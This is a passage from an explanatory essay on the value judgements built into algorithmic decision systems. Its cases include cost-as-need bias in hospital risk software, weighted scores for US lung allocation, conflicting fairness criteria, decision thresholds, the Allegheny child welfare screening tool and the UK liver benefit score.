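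*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work than one company's failed project. It draws on interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described a past project and then discussed an invented one, such as predicting which patients would become seriously ill. The interviewers asked which outcome would make the best target, showed how accurately models could predict each one, and then asked again.

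Most of these data scientists had to start with data collected for another purpose, although textbooks on measurement tell researchers to define a concept before collecting data on it. Besides validity, they wanted a target that a model could predict well, that colleagues could understand, that other schools or clinics could use, and that didn't cost too much. If a target didn't meet these criteria, they might use one from an earlier project, combine several outcomes or adjust the definition. Two of them used a cheap substitute and checked it against the few good measurements they had.

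Participants sometimes switched to a different outcome. One participant, who wanted to predict health complications from diabetes, started with heart disease but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the available test results. The participant was only demonstrating a new method and would have been more cautious with a system for patients. In a clinic, though, the same switch could change which patients get attention, even though the stated goal would still be to predict complications.

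Another participant wanted to measure the "work ethic" of new college students. The team predicted each student's school grades from their test scores and treated grades lower than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. The results matched later drop-out rates well, and while teaching a class, the participant noticed that students who scored low on the measure were more willing to copy homework. This is some evidence that the measure captured something real. But a student with a night job or a sick parent might also get lower grades than predicted, and the measure would count this as poor work ethic.

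Participants were often flexible about validity, but several had firm minimums for accuracy. One used a cut-off of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. Standard procedures might help, but *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) leaves protocols for assessing a target's validity to future research.

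These data scientists were careful. One abandoned a model that predicted coeliac disease test results well, because only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. Another went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define a disease in animals. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. But together with the fieldwork, the interviews suggest that a target can contain a value judgement that nobody on the team meant to make.

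### Medical costs as a proxy for need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Many run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. To identify those patients, many use commercial software that predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year.

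*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products. By industry estimates, such tools score around 200 million people a year in the United States. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th percentile.

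At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Medical tests also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that many Black patients have less trust in the health system and that some doctors perceive them differently. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made Black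 patients look healthier than they were.

The researchers used a simulation to estimate how much this mattered. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

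| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients who were expensive and ill, and a hospital could have defended using any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with the last model as with the first.

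Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, have since described the general problem as predicting A while hoping for B. Here A is cost and B is need. The same problem can arise when an employer predicts supervisors' ratings hoping to find good workers, or when police predict recorded crime hoping to find crime.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a future version. The test is strong evidence that the problem could be fixed, but neither the test nor the plan shows that any hospital changed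 whom it enrolled.

### Hidden in the target, found through the records

Much in this case supports critics of stated objectives. Hospitals wanted to help patients with complex needs, and the software produced a precise score. Choosing spending as the target variable meant judging it an acceptable measure of need, but that judgement looked like a technical detail.

The use of cost as the target was no secret within the industry. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten of the most widely used programs, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. A program could therefore do well because it was designed to predict this questionable target. A fairness check could also have missed the problem if it tested only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients.

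The case also supports the defenders of written objectives. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and target, so they could trace the gap to its cause, then replace the target and measure what changed. They could not have run the same test on a hospital's doctors, because doctors cannot be quickly retrained to pursue a different goal.

Review by doctors did little to correct the problem at this hospital. The doctors saw extra information about each patient and had a say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band. Eligibility rules and other factors also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

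On balance, the case supports keeping records of the target, but it gives less support to the idea that stating a target is enough to expose the judgement in it. The researchers also needed a second measure of need, taken from diagnoses and laboratory results, and they had to think of comparing it with the scores by race. They describe their access as a rare opportunity, since companies usually keep such software private. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the published study named neither the software nor its developer, and that eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment. A patient whose hospital had passed them over couldn't have learned from the study whether this program was the reason.

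The corrected target also contains a value judgement. A count of chronic conditions can rank a patient with five mild illnesses above a patient with one severe illness. It may also miss undiagnosed illnesses, especially among people who have trouble getting care. And it still measures need, although the hospitals originally wanted to know who would benefit. Some very ill patients may be like Household A, which has the highest risk of eviction but gains the least from help.

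## Combining several goals with weights and constraints

A city that cares about both need and benefit doesn't have to choose between them. It can score each household on both and add the two scores together. For the four households facing eviction, a simple formula is

score = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × reduction in risk.

Risk is the chance of eviction without help, the reduction is how far help would lower that chance, and λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. The city helps the two households with the highest scores.

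| λ | Who gets help | Evictions prevented if the city faced these households 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | B and C | 65 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | B and D | 60 |
| 0.5 to two thirds | A and B | 50 |
| Above two thirds | A and D | 30 |

The weight λ determines how much a point of risk counts relative to a point of reduction. When λ is 0.2, four percentage points of risk count as much as one point of reduction. C and D tie at this value, because D's risk is 20 points higher and help lowers C's risk by 5 points more. When λ is 0.5, a point of risk and a point of reduction count equally. When λ is two thirds, one point of risk counts as much as two points of reduction.

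When the weight on need is below 0.2, need hardly matters except to separate households that would benefit about equally. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the city still gives more weight to benefit, but it helps D instead of C because D is in more danger, and accepts five more evictions as a result. From 0.5 to two thirds, need counts for more than benefit. A now gets help, although it benefits little, and B still gets help only because it benefits so much. Above two thirds, the city helps the two households in most danger and prevents fewer than half of the evictions it could have.

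The exchange rate between risk and reduction depends on how each is scaled as well as on the printed weight. Suppose the city sets λ at 0.6, which selects A and B. An analyst then makes the two quantities comparable in a common way, dividing every risk by the highest risk (0.80) and every reduction by the highest reduction (0.40), so that both columns have a maximum of 1. This multiplies the risk figures by 1.25 and the reductions by 2.5, so a point of risk is worth 0.75 points of reduction instead of 1.5. The city now selects B and D, although the weights are still 60% and 40%.

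The same caution applies to Allegheny County's housing score, which gives further homelessness a weight of one half and a jail booking one sixth. These weights imply that one percentage point of homelessness risk counts as much as three points of jail risk only if both risks enter the score as plain probabilities. Weights on groups of people, like those in Rambachan and colleagues' model of hiring, similarly set how much one person's outcomes count relative to another's.

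### Objectives and constraints

The city could instead protect households in danger with a constraint. It might maximise the reduction in risk, but require at least one of the two households it helps to have a risk of 70% or more. B gets the first place because it gains most from help, and D gets the second because it gains more than A. A weight of 0.3 gives the same result.

The two methods can lead to different choices when the facts change. If help lowered the risk for A and D by only one point each, a city using a weight of 0.3 would switch from D to C. A city using the constraint would still have to spend money on A or D, however little good that did.

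Laufer and colleagues identify six problems in the use of optimisation. The choice between weights and constraints belongs to the first, which is that designers may leave a value out or put it in the wrong part of the formula. Second, they may split up decisions that affect each other, as when a transport authority sets road tolls and car-pool lanes separately. Third, the objective may serve only some of the people involved. A company board without union members, for example, might put dividends ahead of pay. The other three problems are poor measurement, undisclosed shortcuts in the calculation, and treating the word "optimal" as a justification, even though anyone can make any decision optimal by choosing a suitable objective and a short enough list of options.

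A constraint rules out some options but gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining options to another. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a city that wants to provide public transport. It could let private companies maximise their profits under a contract that requires a certain level of service to low-income neighbourhoods, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but the agency has a reason to keep extending access until the money runs out, while a company has a reason to stop at what the contract requires. Similarly, if the law requires a developer to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building may contain exactly that number.

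A city that uses a constraint has to set its level carefully, because the minimum may be all that anyone gets. But unlike an objective, a constraint guarantees that minimum. An agency that maximises total access might leave a remote, poor neighbourhood without any buses if it could serve more people elsewhere, and only a constraint would reliably prevent this. Some values also make poor objectives. Safety is one example, because the safest car would never be driven. Car companies advertise that they aim to build the safest cars, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that many really treat safety as a limit on their other decisions.

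### Who gets a lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for sharing donated organs, publishes the weighted sum it uses to rank people waiting for a lung. Earlier rules sorted patients into groups with fixed boundaries, then ranked the patients within each group. In March 2023, OPTN replaced the groups with a single composite score for each patient and each available organ. Lungs were the first organ to move to this system, according to OPTN's briefing paper (2021). OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the old and current weights.

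| Part of the score | Weight before May 2026 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height, in equal parts | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
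| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

While designing the score, OPTN asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare the goals two at a time. Someone might answer that urgency matters twice as much as distance. A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns many such answers into weights, which OPTN's lung committee could consider when choosing its own. But "twice as much" does not specify how many miles should count as much as a month of life. People could learn more about this by using an online tool, described in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), to change the weights and see how the order of patients changed.

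Valapour and colleagues also used simulations to test six versions of the score on records of people who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Simulated deaths on the list were 36% to 47% lower than under the earlier system, and the fall was larger when distance had less weight and urgency had more. The earlier score had given urgency twice as much weight as survival after a transplant. OPTN eventually weighted the two equally, which meant more transplants for the people likely to live longest afterwards.

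Even with equal weights, the exchange rate between these two goals isn't fixed. For patients aged 12 or over, the old formula for urgency was

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient who can expect to live the whole year gets no points. One who can expect to live half the year gets about 4, and one who is about to die gets close to 25. Survival after a transplant follows a straight line, with 5 points for each expected year up to five. So the difference between a full year and half a year on the waiting list counts as much as ten months of life after a transplant. The difference between half a year and no time at all counts as much as four years.

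Readers cannot tell from a table listing two weights of 25 that the curve favours patients close to death, though there may be good reasons for such a curve.

### Two corrections

People with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Earlier rules gave priority to patients with exactly the donor's blood type, which protected type O patients from some of the competition for type O lungs. The 2023 score dropped that priority and awarded points for blood type instead. Neeraj Sinha wrote in a public comment to OPTN that transplant rates for type O patients then fell unexpectedly, because the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping the priority. In September 2023 OPTN raised the points for type O to 5, and the rate improved.

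The correction didn't end the problem. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of early results, reports that transplants rose and waiting-list deaths fell under the new score, but that disparities continued for type O patients. In October 2025 the lung committee was working on a plan to improve their access (OPTN, 2025).

By then the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found a different problem. The organisations that recover organs from donors were increasingly offering lungs out of order, skipping patients near the top of the list. This happened with about 15% of lungs in 2024. One suggested explanation is that working through the list takes too long when many hospitals appear near the top. A committee member estimated that reaching the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours. OPTN's Board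 asked the committee to consider changes that would make the list easier to follow.

The committee looked at simulations that varied the weight on distance and the scale for converting miles into points. One combination reduced the typical distance by about 100 nautical miles, with a slight increase in waiting-list deaths that was within the margin of error, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). Short patients, many of them women, already had lower transplant rates and might do slightly worse under this combination. Out-of-order offers were also falling without any change to the score. Twelve members recommended leaving the score alone. When the vice chair asked for a second choice in case the Board insisted on acting, nine chose the combination that reduced distance and three abstained.

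Three days later, the Board adopted it by 30 votes to 2. This was an emergency measure, to be followed by public comment (OPTN, 2025). The new score took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently.

To raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15, the Board reduced every other weight by the same proportion. This was a value judgement about who should lose points, though it looks neutral. Type O patients lost 0.28 of the 5 points they had received two years earlier. Sinha wanted the Board to reverse the change, but argued that if it kept the higher weight, it should take all five points from the 20 given to children.

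The new scale for distance matters even more than the new weight. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than a similar patient 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight on distance increased by only half. Those 600 miles used to count as much as three months of expected life after a transplant, and they now count as much as nearly two years.

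### What publishing the weights made possible

OPTN publishes its formulas and weights, so anyone can check these figures, and critics could make specific objections. Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital objected that the new weight would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may depend on organs from far away. William Simmons, a transplant patient, asked the Board to return the five points it had taken from other parts of the score. The Lung Transplant Foundation campaigned for more than 500 public comments. Patients might never have noticed the change if surgeons had simply started giving distance more consideration.

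But people who read only the table of weights could easily miss the most important part of the change. No table could have shown them that type O patients would lose out in 2023, since even the simulations missed this. Exchange rates between goals can also be hard to spot. Under the original weights, being under 18 is worth 20 points, the same as four years of expected life after a transplant. Someone could agree that children deserve priority without agreeing to that rate.

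Some judgements lie outside the score. Sinha points out that the score ranks only people already on the waiting list, so it can't correct decisions about when doctors refer a patient. When organisations skip patients, the published formula no longer describes who gets the lung.

### Values that resist a common scale

Some people object to adding up such different goals at all. Laufer and colleagues note that an objective function fits well with utilitarian ethics, which treats value as measurable. Many philosophers think some pairs of values are *incommensurable*, meaning no common unit measures both.

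In one argument for this view, a doctor can't say whether a lung should go to a child or to an adult who is closer to death. She then learns that the child would live a week longer after the transplant than she had thought, but she probably still can't say. If the two claims had been equal, the extra week should have decided it in the child's favour. So neither claim seems stronger, and they don't seem equal either, which could not happen if each had a number on a single scale. A sceptic might answer that the numbers exist and the doctor is unsure what they are.

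The usual practical reply is that a hospital that refuses to compare the two patients still has to give one of them the lung. If it makes such choices consistently, they imply an exchange rate that researchers can try to estimate. This is a good argument that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the trade-off, but a weaker defence of a particular formula. A doctor who chooses the child today isn't committed to using the same rate for every future pair of patients, whereas a weighted sum applies the same rate to all of them. A hospital could also draw lots, which allocates the lung without ranking the patients.

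People who reject a common scale can still rule out some choices. Household B is in more danger than household C and also gains more from help, so a city that cares only about need and benefit should never help C while turning B away. That excludes two of the six possible pairs, A with C and C with D. The table at the start of this section lists the other four, and choosing among them requires a judgement about how need compares with benefit.

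An agency can also avoid setting an exchange rate by using strict priority, which means serving everyone in the most urgent category before considering anyone else. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this with reserving a fixed share of places for each category. Suppose 40 people are in urgent need and 60 are in less urgent need. With 50 places, strict priority helps all 40 urgent people and 10 of the others, so an urgent person is six times as likely to get a place as a less urgent one. If a budget cut leaves 41 places, an urgent person becomes 60 times as likely to get one. If the agency instead reserves 60% of places for urgent cases, the ratio is 2.25 before and after the cut, but some urgent people get no place in either case.

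Strict priority is more extreme than most weighted sums, because no number of people in the lower category can outweigh one person in the higher. Moon and Guha show that relative gaps between groups can become arbitrarily large under this rule as resources shrink. An agency that adopts the rule when resources are plentiful could find its effects much harsher after a budget cut.

### When fairness criteria conflict

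An organisation that treats fairness as a constraint can still face trade-offs. Researchers have proved that several common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases.

Imagine a court that jails defendants it expects to miss their trial. It sees 100 people from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss trial if released | 50 | 20 |
| Court jails | 50 | 20 |
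| Jailed people who would have missed trial | 40 | 16 |
| Jailed people who would have attended | 10 | 4 |

The court's decisions look fair by two measures but not by a third. In both groups, 80% of the people it jails would have missed their trial, and it jails 80% of the people who would have missed their trial. But among people who would have attended, it jails 10 out of 50 in the first group (20%) and 4 out of 80 in the second (5%).

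Better intentions wouldn't remove the gap. If both 80% figures stay the same, the court must wrongly jail one person for every four it rightly jails. More people in the first group would miss trial, so the court wrongly jails more of its members, and they make up a larger share of the smaller number who would have attended. The court could equalise these shares by jailing 12 more people from the second group who would have attended, but then only half of those it jailed from that group would have missed their trial. The conflict disappears if both groups miss trial equally often or if the court makes no mistakes. But a court that made no mistakes would jail 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second, so it would fail another common test of fairness, which requires it to jail the same share of each group.

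*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes a compromise that uses both weights and a constraint. The designers give one weight to each missed case and another to each false alarm, then minimise the weighted total. They also limit how far the rate of missed cases may differ between groups, for instance to five percentage points. Setting the weights makes the designers state how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which they might otherwise have left unsaid.

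The designers still have to decide how large a difference between the groups to allow, and the resulting system may have a difference as large as that limit. They also have to choose which error rate the limit applies to. The imaginary court would satisfy a limit on the difference in miss rates, because it misses 20% of cases in both groups, yet it wrongly jails people in the first group at four times the rate of the second.

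## Cut-offs, groupings and time limits

Wu and colleagues include in the objective how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Many organisations never write that comparison down. They train a model to predict as accurately as possible, and later someone picks the score at which an investigator visits a family. The objective is the same whichever score that person picks, so people who read only the objective can't tell how cautious the system will be. Designers also decide how to combine the scores of people who live together and how many years ahead the model should predict. Either choice can change who gets help or who comes under suspicion.

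### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a child will come to serious harm if a welfare agency leaves the family alone. The agency can err by investigating a family whose child would have been safe (a false alarm) or by not investigating a family whose child then comes to harm (a miss). Let F measure how bad a false alarm is and M how bad a miss is, with correct decisions scored as zero.

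If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Investigating is better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

An agency that thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad should investigate when the probability is above 0.5. An agency that uses a threshold of 0.1 is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, because 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

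In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, the chance of harm is 5% for 600, 15% for 200, 30% for 150 and 60% for the remaining 50.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Families investigated | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 200 | 125 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 400 | 295 | 30 |

Every row uses the same model and predictions. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.1 prevents 30 misses and causes 170 more false alarms, or almost six for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile for an agency that would accept nine false alarms to prevent one miss, but not for one that would accept only three.

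The formula needs accurate probabilities. If 20% of the families given a 10% risk by the model come to harm, a threshold of 0.1 treats a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also assumes that investigating prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, an agency that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should raise its threshold to about 0.18.

A budget can also set a threshold without anyone comparing the two kinds of mistake. Allegheny County, for example, limits rental assistance to 100 tenants a month, so its cut-off does not show how the county weighs those mistakes. But whoever set the budget decided roughly how many people at risk would go without help.

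### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this risk brings values into science itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

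Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different levels of assurance that the vaccine is safe. If the laboratory reports a probability instead of a verdict, each of them can decide whether it is high enough.

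This advice is attractive for anyone building an automated decision system. Analysts would supply the probabilities, and elected officials would set the threshold in public. Rambachan and colleagues recommend much the same division of labour for a society that builds its own system.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1. Jeffrey thought this confused having a degree of confidence with accepting a statement about it.

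In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) raises the more practical objection that scientists make risky judgements before they have any probability to report. In one of her examples, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Some slides were borderline, and pathologists who looked at the same set at different times counted different numbers of cancers. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Officials who later receive an estimate of the danger can't undo those judgements by choosing a different threshold.

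Justin Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* and Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* extend the argument to software that predicts reoffending. Biddle describes its design as a series of trade-offs that reflect values. Johnson criticises the idea that values affect only the software's input data and the decisions people make with its results, because that leaves out the choices designers make in between. For example, one program might give a defendant a 30% chance of arrest for anything within two years, and another might give the same defendant a 10% chance of conviction for a violent crime within five. Both figures could be accurate, but a judge who saw only one would already have a particular view of what matters.

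Following Jeffrey's advice still moves one judgement from the analyst to officials, who can argue about it. But this works only if the officials see probabilities, and many systems show them something else.

### One score for a whole family

State law requires an investigation if a caller to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other allegations of neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate, and since August 2016 screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county holds hundreds of facts about the people named in a call, which screeners struggle to use systematically. The tool condenses these facts into a score, which should help most when the caller's account is incomplete.

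In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, published *The Devil is in the Details*, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues' audit of the tool. The county gave the auditors records of calls from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights in several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors concentrated on the version in use in 2021.

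That version predicts whether the county will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years of the call. Removal is an awkward proxy for harm because the agency makes the removals and the tool influences whom the agency investigates.

The model produces a probability for each child, but screeners don't see it. After what they called "considerable debate and discussion", the developers divided the probabilities into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the child records in their test data. A score of 20 means a child's estimated risk would have been in the top 5% of those older records. It doesn't mean that removal is likely, since fewer than half of the children with the top score are removed.

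If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child on the call is under 16, the screener has to send the case for investigation unless a supervisor overrides the rule. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the county recommends not investigating. Otherwise the screener decides.

The formula for thresholds can reveal the value judgement hidden in the bands. If children who score 18 had a one-in-four chance of removal, for example, the mandatory rule would imply that a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. If they had a one-in-ten chance, a miss would be at least nine times as bad. A council member who wanted to debate this ratio would need to know the probability at the cut-off, which "18 out of 20" doesn't provide. Even then, the ratio would be rough, because removal is an imperfect measure of harm.

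The county also had to choose how to turn several children's scores into one. The ACLU gives the example of a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The county could show the screener only the five-year-old's score, or all three scores. Its actual rule applies the highest score to every child, so the family counts as "high risk".

Taking the highest score among siblings makes high scores more common. The scale is set so that about 15% of individual children in the test data score 18 or more. If three siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored 18 or more would be about 39%. The real increase is smaller because the model uses many of the same facts for each sibling, so their scores tend to be similar.

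Giving each household a single label also widens the gap between racial groups. When the auditors looked at children separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell into each band, except at scores of 1 and 20. With one label per household, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. Family size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

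There is a reasonable case for the county's rule of using the highest score in a household. Staff already had to assess every child named in a call before the tool existed, and a younger sister's low score does not make a teenager in danger any safer. An agency that cares most about the child at greatest risk might choose this rule deliberately. But it should then also test the tool by household. The developers mostly reported how well individual children's scores predicted what happened to those children. When the auditors measured performance by household, as the county uses the tool, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false alarms and larger racial disparities.

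### Records with no time limit

The developers also had to decide which facts the model could use. For the first version, they kept a variable if it passed a statistical cut-off. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they call this cut-off "rather arbitrary" and the result of "trial and error". It was a value-laden choice because, as the ACLU points out, it could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis or past use of public benefits made an investigation more likely.

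Several variables record whether something has *ever* happened. A parent who once spent time in the county jail is flagged permanently, whatever the charge and whether or not a court convicted them. The tool predicts outcomes over the next two years, but these variables count events from any point in the past. In the county's data, the jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. The variable for contact with the juvenile probation system applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of others.

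The auditors retrained the model without these variables to see what they contributed. Accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For households with five or more people on the call, the gap between the shares of Black and non-Black families recommended for investigation fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. These variables therefore explain only a small part of the gap, but the county could have dropped them with almost no loss of accuracy by its own measure. The ACLU concludes that including them is a policy choice.

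The county might reply that it wanted staff to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", a goal listed in a 2018 evaluation. But public records are much fuller for some families than for others. A parent's visits to a public clinic appear in the county's data, while visits to a private therapist probably do not. Among people whose records were otherwise identical, a history of using public behavioural health services raised the score by up to three points.

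### The county's defence

Allegheny County did more to examine its tool than most agencies do. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), it commissioned an ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before launch and an independent impact evaluation afterwards. Dare and Gambrill described such tools in general as more accurate and more transparent than the alternatives. The county agreed, calling its tool "inherently more transparent" than existing ways of making decisions. The county had not commented on the ACLU's findings when the audit came out.

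The impact evaluation, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, had more favourable findings on race than the audit. It found that the gap between the agency's case-opening rates for Black and white children narrowed after the tool was introduced.

These findings are compatible because the evaluation looked at what happened when screeners used the tool alongside their own judgement, while the audit looked mostly at the labels the tool produces. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research by Cheng and colleagues as showing that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. According to the ACLU, the racial gap in screeners' decisions was 11 percentage points smaller than it would have been if they had always followed the tool.

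How binding the threshold is therefore matters, as well as where it is set. A wrong score does less damage if a screener can freely ignore it than if it triggers an investigation unless a supervisor steps in. But screeners correct the tool partly by guesswork. They don't see the values of the variables behind a score, and some told researchers that they disregard a high score when they think poverty is the main reason for it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes other research in which screeners were told so little about the tool that they made a game of working out how it behaved.

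By 2023 the county was using a third version, apparently with the same rule for high scores. The dispute over how the county adopted the tool has continued. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, published in October 2026, examines the county's documents. They record six community meetings about the project, where presenters explained that the tool would use only data the county already held. But the external stakeholders named in the process evaluation are staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list doesn't include parents who had been through an investigation, although they might have had strong views about the highest-score rule.

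### Counting five years of life

The United Kingdom's system for allocating livers shows how much a time limit can matter. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates organs, set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers to adults. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by how much longer each would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. NHSBT introduced this Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018.

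NHSBT calculates the score from survival over five years only, although most people would expect such a score to favour the young, who have more years to gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. Counting only the first five years, the 30-year-old gains 2 years from a transplant and the 65-year-old gains 4.

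| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | The 65-year-old |
| 20 | 17 | 11 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 37 | 11 | The 30-year-old |

The order of the two patients changes at 14 years. With a five-year limit, both survive the whole period after a transplant, so they score the same on post-transplant survival and the liver goes to whoever would die sooner without it.

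Something similar happens with real patients. Researchers modelled the scores of people assessed for liver transplants in Edinburgh, whose disease was about equally severe at all ages. After a transplant, the score predicted a median survival of 1,599 days for patients aged 60 or over and 1,573 days for those aged 25 to 49, out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The older group's median benefit score was almost twice the younger group's. The same study, which seven patient organisations quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that some older patients not yet ill enough to join the list would outrank many younger patients with very severe disease.

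A main argument for the new score was that, unlike the old measure of disease severity, it would take account of survival after the transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that, ironically, the five-year limit means this half of the score hardly affects the ranking.

The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people. Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be. They also observe that public information about the score focuses on its inputs, such as age and blood tests, although what it predicts often matters more for fairness.

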